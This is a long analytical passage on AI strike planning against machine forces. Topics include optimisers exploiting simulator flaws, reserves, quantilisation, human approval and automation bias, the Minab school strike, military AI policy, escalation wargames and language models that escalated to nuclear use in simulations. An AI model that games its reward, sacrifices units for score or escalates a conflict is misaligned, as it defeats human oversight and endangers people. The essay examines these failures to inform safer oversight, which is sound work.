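Optimisation tends to remove anything that doesn't contribute to the score, including reserves. Suppose one harbour plan uses every missile. It scores 20 points if the enemy has only the launch sites staff know about, but 2 if there is another site. A second plan keeps four missiles back and scores 16 and 12 points in those cases. A planner that considers only the known sites will use every missile, even if its simulator predicts both cases perfectly. Keeping the reserve is better if the chance of a hidden site is above about 29%.

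The training that Park, Logie and colleagues describe gave an agent little reason to prepare for surprises. The agent played about a million battles in two weeks, always with the same equipment and terrain and against an enemy that followed a human-written plan. It was rewarded for protecting its own units, destroying the enemy's and reaching set locations, but not for maintaining supplies or gathering intelligence, which the researchers list as goals for later work. In ten test battles the agent's side destroyed every enemy unit with few losses, but these tests used the same scenario.

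The researchers expect real operations to differ from the training. Estimates of enemy strength will be wrong, weather will change which ground is passable, and units will lose contact with headquarters. An adversary AI force could cause other surprises, such as by updating its software overnight, and a plan with no reserve would leave little to respond with.

### Testing the remedies

Training and testing in several simulators helps when they have different flaws. Suppose a plan exploits a flaw in one of five simulators, scoring 200 there and 20 in each of the others, for an average of 56. An ordinary plan that scores 75 in all five beats it. But if the first plan scored 500 in the flawed simulator, its average would rise to 116 and it would win. The median is safer than the average because a single simulator can't change it as much. Goecks and colleagues recommend varied terrain, equipment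 and locations in training, but call it an open question how much variety is enough.

Different simulators can also share an error. Five teams might all base their enemy drones on the same intelligence report or, if there is no report, on the same guess. Agreement among their simulators would then be weak evidence of how a real AI force would behave.

Robust optimisation handles uncertainty by choosing a plan that performs acceptably across a range of situations. The strictest version picks the plan with the best worst case. In the harbour example, this is the plan with the reserve, because its worst result is 12 points and the other plan's is 2. When there is no hidden site, the plan with the reserve scores 4 points less than the other plan. The method also depends on which situations people include. It won't account for a hidden site if nobody lists one, and if people list every imaginable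 disaster, the planner may find no acceptable plan.

A less strict approach is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the plan that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed this idea as info-gap theory and also teaches the optimiser's curse (Ben-Haim, 2020, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*). If the harbour's commander needs an average of 10 points, the plan with the reserve meets the minimum whatever the chance of a hidden site, while the plan that uses every missile meets it only up to a chance of about 56%. If the commander needs 18 points, only the plan that uses every missile can deliver that, and only if the chance is below about 11%. The right amount of caution therefore depends on what the commander needs to achieve.

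Reserves are simpler because staff can require them without predicting the surprise. They work best as a fixed limit rather than a penalty. But a missile held back for next week can't protect a ship today, and it may be no use against the surprise that comes. Time can also serve as a reserve. A plan that still works if a unit arrives two hours late is less likely to fail because of one blocked road.

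Limiting the search can help when very large errors are rare. In the simulator-flaw example, comparing ten plans gave the best result in the table. Another option is to pick at random from the top tenth of the plans, a method Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and called quantilisation. This would choose a plan that exploits the flaw about one time in ten, and the average true value would be about 63, compared with 20 for always taking the highest of 1,000 scores. *Embedded Agency* attributes the underlying problem to "optimizing too hard", which takes a system away from typical cases, where the measure still works.

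Both limits have a serious weakness. Nobody knows in advance how much search is too much, because the planner's users see the plans' scores but not their true values. Picking at random from the top plans also protects the commander only if flawed plans are rare among the candidates. A reinforcement learner that has spent a million battles learning to exploit a flaw may offer hardly any plans that don't exploit it.

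Independent evaluation is probably the most useful remedy, because it can reveal a bad reward as well as a bad simulator. A fresh test of the chosen plan is enough if the optimiser's curse is the only problem. In the example with 1,000 equal options, the winner that scored 82 would average 50 when tested again. Staff have to accept that second result, though. If they instead retest the top 50 plans and choose the one with the highest new score, they will repeat the mistake on a smaller scale, because that plan will look worth about 72 when its true value is still 50.

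A fresh test in the same simulator can't reveal the simulator's own flaws. Goecks and colleagues trained an agent in the OpSim simulator on 212,000 battles, took the version with the highest average reward, and ran it through 100 more battles. This was a fair check on whether its high average was luck, but any flaw in OpSim would have affected both sets of battles. They also recommend playing the agent against a rule-based commander or another learner during training, and they found visualisation tools essential for spotting unintended behaviour. For a military planner, it would be better still for people outside the development team to run these checks in a separate simulator, using field data where they exist.

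People also need to check what the plan does, since a plan can pass every simulation and still serve the wrong aim. Goecks and colleagues found that their trained policies would sacrifice units for a higher final reward, a trade a human commander might not accept. The researchers subtracted points for lost units, but found it hard to balance that penalty against the other goals.

AGAMOTTO's failure was easy to see because Corbett recorded kills and losses as well as the total reward. Staff could do the same in the harbour case by tracking how much food reaches the city while the planner optimises something else. That figure is a useful check only while it is kept separate from the score. If developers keep adjusting the planner until the simulated deliveries look good, they have made deliveries a target too.

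## What human approval can and cannot control

Defenders of AI planning argue that a person stays in control because the software only proposes plans and a person decides whether to use them. For example, a staff officer may notice that a high-scoring harbour plan uses every missile, and the commander can then refuse it. But approval keeps a person in control only if they see the plan that units will carry out, have the time and information to judge it, can find good alternatives that the software left out, and are free to refuse. If any of these conditions is not met, a person still signs the order and is responsible for it, but the software may have determined most of its contents.

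Approval works best when a plan contains a mistake that an expert can recognise. An experienced officer would have caught the mistake in the DASH-2 plan that used an infrared sensor under a cloudy sky. A commander may also know things that nobody entered into the software, such as a clinic that opened yesterday or a ceasefire that diplomats expect tomorrow. Approval also helps establish who made the decision, which matters because the laws of war place duties on people.

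### What the person decides

"Human control" can mean at least three arrangements, which differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Form of control | What the person decides | If the person does nothing | In the harbour case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | Whether this strike goes ahead | No strike | The commander approves tonight's attack on the control station |
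| Supervision with power to stop | Whether to interrupt what the software has started | The strike goes ahead | Software fires interceptors while an operator watches |
| Approval of aims alone | The goal, area and limits, in advance | Strikes go ahead | The commander orders software to keep the port open for a week, and it chooses the targets |

Academic writers usually call approval of each strike "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop". Just Security roughly matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

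A tired or distracted operator delays good strikes when each one needs approval, and lets bad ones through when strikes go ahead unless the operator stops them. An operator who needs 30 seconds to understand a strike also can't judge whether to stop it if the software allows only 20.

A military can switch between these arrangements without changing the equipment. According to Just Security, the company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, who watches and can intervene. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target.

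One approval can also cover so much that the commander is approving aims rather than particular strikes. Smack's Omega sequences strikes over a month or two. If a commander approves the whole sequence on the first day, the information behind the last strikes will be weeks old when they launch, unless someone reviews each strike again beforehand. An approval can also become outdated within minutes. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers hunting the individual tanks.

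### Three hundred options and a filter

Two of the DASH-2 tools each produced about 300 options per problem. A person who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to read them all. Each tool produced about 6,000 options in an hour, so 100 people would have to read without a break to keep up with one tool. A minute is also very little time to check the weapon, the weather and who lives near the target.

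Software can reduce the number of options the commander has to read by merging near-copies, dropping those that no unit could execute and showing only the best three. This is sensible, but it settles part of the decision before the commander sees the options. Suppose that 280 of the 300 harbour options use every missile and 20 keep a reserve. If the software ranks options by launch sites destroyed, the 20 with a reserve will probably rank too low to appear. The commander then picks one of three ways to use every missile, after the filtering has already settled the more important question of whether to keep a reserve.

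The commander could refuse all three plans, but refusing wouldn't reveal what other plans were available. It may also look like choosing to do nothing, since most people compare a plan with the others in front of them.

Human staffs also narrow the options before a commander sees them, but the commander can ask which ideas they dropped and why, and different officers will drop different ones. Developers could make the software record what it dropped and why. The objection therefore applies to filters that the commander can't inspect. To control the decision, a commander must approve the filter's rules as well as the plan. Those rules might require the shortlist to include options with different targets and missiles, and one with no strike.

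Staff can also check a filter by reading a random sample of what it rejected. If one rejected option in ten is better than anything on the shortlist, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If only one in a hundred is better, the chance falls to about 18%. Reading the sample takes 20 minutes at one minute per option, and the check only works if the reader can recognise a better plan.

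### Time and volume in the Iran war

The US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest public case of AI-supported targeting. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said a human was still in the loop, but AI was doing analysis that used to take days. This was an outside expert's estimate, and CBS noted that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using AI.

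A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each target depends on how many people share the work. If each target needs three separate checks and 50 people each work one eight-hour shift a day, each check can take eight minutes. With five people, it can take 48 seconds.

Anthropic's language model Claude was among the tools in use. A source familiar with Claude's military role told CBS that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that people still ran the targeting process. Anthropic's terms also required humans to make any targeting decision. A summary can still influence that decision, because the person making it may never see a detail the summary leaves out. None of these accounts describes a campaign against AI forces or a planner that learned from simulated battles, so they are evidence about human review at high volume, not about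 strike planning against machines.

In an experiment by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024), people solved logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who didn't. A military that tests its review screens with unhurried staff could therefore choose the wrong design for wartime.

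### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to software recommendations. It leads people to accept bad advice and to overlook problems because the software raised no alarm.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how a robot's advice affects simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one of the images as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile at it. The robot then gave random advice. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were ordinary volunteers who had only a brief look at the images, so trained officers with other evidence would probably do better. Still, the experiment shows that bad advice can sway people even when they imagine that the stakes are serious.

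Professionals trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which they could ignore. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose recommendations had no errors.

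A little knowledge of AI may even make people trust it more. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Neither study involved commanders approving strike plans, so applying the results to them is an inference.

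Reliable software can also make human review less effective, even when nobody is careless. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 recommended strikes contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches half of these but wrongly refuses 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer then refuses about 64 strikes, and about 49 of those refusals are mistakes. After seeing superiors overturn three refusals in four, many reviewers would refuse less often. The reviewer already misses 15 bad strikes, and would miss 24 if they started catching only a fifth of the errors.

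### When explanations help

A common proposal is for the planner to explain its recommendations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested AI explanations on people who were judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school entrance questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had a more encouraging result with mazes, finding that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. The difference between the two studies suggests that strike planners could test an explanation by whether it gives a reviewer something to check. "This site scores 82 because it is a high-value target" fails that test, while "The record calls this building a barracks, and nobody has compared it with new images for nine years" passes because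 it identifies a weakness the reviewer can investigate.

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the software's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. A commander would have to sketch a plan before opening the software's list, which would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

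### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

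In early March, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible for the strike on an Iranian girls' school but had not reached a final conclusion, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, which ran the war, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The report was still unpublished in September.

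The fullest account of the investigation's findings is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on anonymous officials who took part in it. They said two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. The newspaper puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The officials described an accumulation of smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. These failures included a rushed schedule for finalising targets, cuts in civilian protection staff, too much reliance on AI and outdated intelligence. The records still listed the site as a military facility, although it had openly operated as a school for years. One analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

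A UN fact-finding mission found in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission also said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime. As of 21 September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

The evidence about AI's role is weaker. Staff had entered the site, with its wrong classification, into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff coordinate operations. The site then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said that Maven had cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some Central Command staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible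 for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. CBS News could not verify whether anyone had used Claude in the strike.

No public evidence shows that AI misidentified the school, because the wrong label was already in the records. It is also not public whether software or people moved the site up the list, so the public evidence does not show that AI chose the school. But according to the investigators, some staff assumed that the software was checking the data, while its maker considered the data the government's responsibility. This account conflicts with the claim that AI had no part in the error. It fits the second kind of automation bias, in which people take the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

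The strike passed through a process that traditionally includes analysts, lawyers and commanders. Another approver reading the same record would have done little good, but someone with a different source of information might have helped. Specialists in civilian harm had routinely reviewed targets in recent years, but none reviewed this one. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and the officials said that commanders had also decided not to involve it. The officials could not tell whether a review would have caught the mistake.

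Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it said it had already caught some. This is a good use of software because it gives the reviewer something specific to check. But it could also strengthen the habit the investigators criticised if staff start to treat unflagged targets as verified.

A planner for strikes on AI forces would depend on similar records. A former drone workshop could become a school, as a corner of a naval base did, and the people approving the strike would have the same trouble finding out about the change.

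### What the rules require

At a congressional human rights commission hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to prevent harm, and said that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She offered an expert's judgement without a measured error rate, but it agrees with the experiments on automation bias.

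US policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The latest public text of Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition and that US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation. People who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

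The directive also covers weapons, and planning software is not a weapon. Software that writes the shortlist for a missile strike can determine much of the outcome without selecting and engaging a target itself. Just Security says it is unclear how the directive would apply to AI agents that propose courses of action, and suggests that the next version clarify this.

That version was due in early September under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update and requires a review every year. Oliverio's article, published about two weeks after the deadline, still describes the 2023 requirement as current. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable for the use of AI and requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Supervision by someone who can stop the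 system would meet that definition, so an update that followed it closely would not have to require approval of each strike.

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, considers moving from "human in the loop" systems to ones that people only monitor. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, the doctrine adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying any, and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tools they use.

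When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. What the assurance covers depends on which decisions count as critical. Few people would deny that launching a missile is one. Choosing the rule that reduces 300 options to three probably wouldn't count, although it can matter as much.

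Congress could write a stricter rule into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported in the autumn that it had not moved since.

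Britain's policy sounds more restrictive than the American one but allows similar discretion. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepted that this involvement might be real-time supervision or setting the system's limits in advance. British policy could therefore allow approval of aims alone where the context made that appropriate. Neither country's standard specifies how much time a reviewer must have or what information the reviewer must see.

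Later US changes have mostly concerned organisation. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes, and plans for it to start operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for career paths, buying powers and the choice of a commander, but none concerning who must approve a strike.

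Written rules also depend on staff to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. This may be partly because some of the projects were still at an early stage. The office that helps teach those principles was allowed to hire ten people but had only three in February, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other positions.

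## Whether faster planning against machines makes war safer

Two arguments could justify giving people a smaller part in strikes on AI forces. One is that the enemy's machines act so fast that a military will lose if it waits for its staff. The other is that strikes on machines spare people and so are less likely to widen a war. Both arguments are strongest for shooting down an incoming drone and much weaker for a planned strike on the force that sent it.

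### The argument from speed

The first argument has four steps:

1. AI forces act faster than human staffs can plan.
2. The slower side loses.
3. Human review is what makes a side slow.
4. A military should therefore delegate planning, and perhaps approval, to software.

Senior American officials support the first two. Harper reported that General Caine told the September conference that advantage will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first. New Kerala's *Drones and AI Will Define Future Warfare, US Army Warns Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Congress that human operators alone cannot respond fast enough to drone swarms.

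There is also evidence that software can greatly speed up staff work. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe a demonstration in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote during the Iran war that AI can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds, but added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

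The case for delegation is strongest in defence against a mass drone attack. Suppose 60 drones reach the harbour within two minutes, and a crew needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. Four crews can approve 32 interceptions in that time, so the other 28 drones are not engaged, however many interceptors are available. If an officer instead authorises software to engage any attacking drone that enters a marked area, the number of interceptors becomes the limit. Requiring separate approvals in this situation could lead to deaths in the port.

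Navies accepted this reasoning long ago. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that US Navy ships use as a last-ditch defence, and the worry that faster combat will turn human operators into liabilities. Competition could spread the practice, since a state that would rather keep people in charge may still delegate to machines because it expects its rival to. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control.

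### Where the time goes

The third step holds only where human review takes up much of the total time. The table compares two decisions, with invented times.

| Stage | Planned strike on a control station | Interception of an incoming drone |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify the target | 6 hours | 5 seconds |
| Choose the means | 1 hour | 1 second |
| Human review | 30 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Prepare, launch and reach the target | 4.5 hours | 9 seconds |
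| Total | 12 hours | 30 seconds |

Removing the review halves the time for the interception but saves only 4% of the time for the strike. A planner that chose the means in seconds would save another hour, and staff could use some of that hour for a longer review. Real times vary widely, and a strike on a launcher that is about to move would fall between the two columns.

Intelligence is often the slow part of a planned strike, and faster planning may only mean that someone acts sooner on a bad record, like the one behind the Minab school strike. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the attention to AI in the Iran strikes obscured a deeper question about how far militaries are trading deliberation for speed.

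Communications can also be the bottleneck, but this supports automating the drones rather than the planning. Burgess Laird points out in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that remotely piloted drones depend on links that introduce delays and that an enemy can jam. A drone that makes its own decisions avoids this problem, but an AI planner at headquarters still needs the same links to receive reports and send orders, whether or not a person approves its plans.

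Faster decisions don't help a force that has run out of missiles. It also matters how quickly a force can field and update its weapons, which can take weeks or years. Caine attributed the drones' results in Ukraine to cheap weapons that armies had fielded and adapted quickly and produced in large numbers. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight obstacles to fielding military AI, including bureaucracy, industrial limits and the difficulty of integrating new systems. Steckler writes about adoption rather than the tempo of battle, but a side that takes two years to field an update could lose to one that takes two weeks, even if both approve strikes equally fast.

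The last step also does not follow from the others. A military can speed up review by preparing options in advance, adding reviewers or deciding beforehand what would make a strike unacceptable. It can also delegate interception without delegating attack. Task & Purpose reported that David Deptula, the retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, draws a similar distinction between AI that supports the process of finding and striking a target and AI that controls it.

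Interception is easier to delegate for reasons besides time. The target is already approaching, the defended area has known boundaries, and stopping a drone usually kills nobody. The danger is that the system misidentifies an aircraft. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Delegation is therefore safer when the area is clear of other aircraft and a person can switch the system off. A planned strike hits targets in places the attacker doesn't control, where mistakes are harder to notice, and the other side has to decide how to respond.

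### Why losing a machine might matter less

The second argument is that destroying uncrewed machines kills few people, and states retaliate mainly when their people die. If both claims are true, a war in which each side's planners aim strikes at the other's machines should be easier to contain. Armies already want machines to take the first losses. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, told The Washington Times (2026) about plans for robots, instead of soldiers, to make first contact with an enemy.

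Real incidents give the argument some support. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia answered with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with these two cases and also cites Iran's destruction of a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if anyone had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

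Incidents like these differ in many ways besides whether there was a crew, so Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, designed a wargame that varied only that. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. In four games the aircraft was a Predator drone. In the other three it was a crewed MC-12, and all four people aboard died.

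None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed protests at the United Nations, fighter escorts, a show of force or flights further from the border. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

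The players' discussions help explain the result. Players on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But in all the games, players talked mostly about practical matters, such as preventing another attack. Those who had lost a drone also worried about looking weak more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and one of their teams threatened force if Katunia attacked again.

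Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so the difference does not depend only on deaths.

### How far the drone result carries

Lin-Greenberg's result is good evidence that officers react less strongly to one lost drone than to one lost crew. That result is harder to extend to strikes on AI forces. The players were American, and elected leaders might weigh public anger differently. The games had only one side, so Katunia never responded to the teams' moves. The drone was also remotely piloted, so the experiment did not involve AI.

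The size of the attack matters more. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response, especially if the losses seriously weaken a military. Strike planners are usually meant to cause such losses. Destroying 200 drones on the ground in their own country might kill nobody but still leave that country unable to defend itself. Its leaders would probably respond more forcefully than they would to the loss of one old Predator.

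Risking machines instead of people can also make confrontations more common. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in a 2023 paper that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the state that sends them. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons will make low-intensity conflicts between well-matched states more likely, and that some of these conflicts will grow. Lin-Greenberg partly agrees. In a talk covered in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he described drones as producing more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, and in another wargame he found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

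The total risk of war depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each one is to lead to war. Suppose two countries have two incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 20% chance of leading to war. The chance of war that year is 36%. If drones cut the chance per incident to 5% but bring ten incidents a year, the chance of war rises to 40%. With five incidents, it would be 23%. Lin-Greenberg's experiment provides evidence about the chance per incident, but nobody has a good estimate of how many more incidents there would be.

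The assumption that attacking machines hurts nobody is weakest for the targets a planner is likely to select. If one control station directs 50 drones, attacking the station takes far fewer missiles than attacking every drone, so a planner that minimises missile use will tend to select it. But operators, technicians and guards work at the station. A data centre may be an even more efficient target, and disabling it could shut down a hospital's records as well as the drones. A more thorough search for efficient ways to defeat machines can therefore lead to attacks that endanger people.

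Laird warns that attacking command systems carries another risk, because radars, air defences and command networks often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In his hypothetical case, NATO uses autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force. Russian leaders might think an attack on their nuclear deterrent had begun and feel pressure to use it before they lost it. This danger could be greatest when very few people had been killed.

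### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

A 2020 game by the American research organisation RAND shows how attacks on machines might lead to deaths. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, describes how it unfolded:

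- China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States tried to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision system, with little effect because the ship was not very modern.
- Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
- On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
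- China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
- Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
- China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties. China declared victory, and the American players said that they would have considered attacking its carriers next.

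The Chinese side may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk. Its opponents eventually decided this behaviour was unacceptable and attacked a crewed vessel in response. This is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's experiment, because his teams responded to a single loss and several players worried about what would happen after the next one.

RAND's researchers concluded that the mix of people and machines affects the risk of escalation. They expected the least escalation where people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, roughly as on the allied side. They expected the most where machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's position. But the allied side lost the initiative, because China largely determined when the conflict would intensify. The game lends some support to the claim that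 the slower side loses. It also suggests that the faster side can gain a temporary advantage by making the war more dangerous for both sides.

RAND's summary reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also reports that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because putting people at risk shows commitment. If so, using machines instead of crews would reduce the harm from an attack but make an attack more likely.

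This was one exploratory game, with no comparison game in which people made all the decisions. Different players could have produced a different ending. Neither country had such forces at scale in 2020, so the participants had to imagine how the machines would behave. The game can reveal a route to escalation that planners might overlook, but it cannot show how likely that route is.

### Wargames played by language models

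Other studies use language models as the players in war games. The best-known early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024). Eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for two simulated weeks. All five models tested escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which developers replaced long ago, so the study is now dated.

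*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models' choices depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the game.

Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three such models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows whether escalation in such games comes from the model, the instructions or the scenario, because the samples are small and the experiments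 lack controls. Another article in War on the Rocks calls it a category error to treat games played only by language models as wargames, because people run wargames to learn how people reason.

The simulations are relevant to strike planning mainly where a language model writes or ranks the options, because they don't show how a search or reinforcement-learning planner behaves. A language model chooses an action by continuing a text, so what it learned from human writing about crises affects its choice. A search or reinforcement-learning planner's choice depends instead on its score or reward. If the reward counts destroyed launchers but leaves out the harm of a wider war, the planner will escalate whenever that destroys more launchers. If the reward penalizes every loss heavily, the planner may not fight at all.

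CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* more directly addresses how people respond to a rival's AI. It reports on 2023 crisis games that randomly varied what players knew about the other side's AI, and it questions how much evidence supports the common prediction of "flash wars".

### How two sensible planners can start a fight

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, perhaps because its own seller had a better reputation and planned to buy the book only after finding a customer. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round, and it passed $23 million before anyone noticed.

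Planners could interact in the same way. Suppose each of two countries has software that sets the readiness of its uncrewed forces in proportion to the readiness it detects on the other side. Country A's software multiplies the detected level by *a*, and country B's by *b*. If a false alarm raises A's readiness by one unit, B raises its own by *b* units, and A responds to that with *a* × *b* units. The effect shrinks with each round if *a* × *b* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

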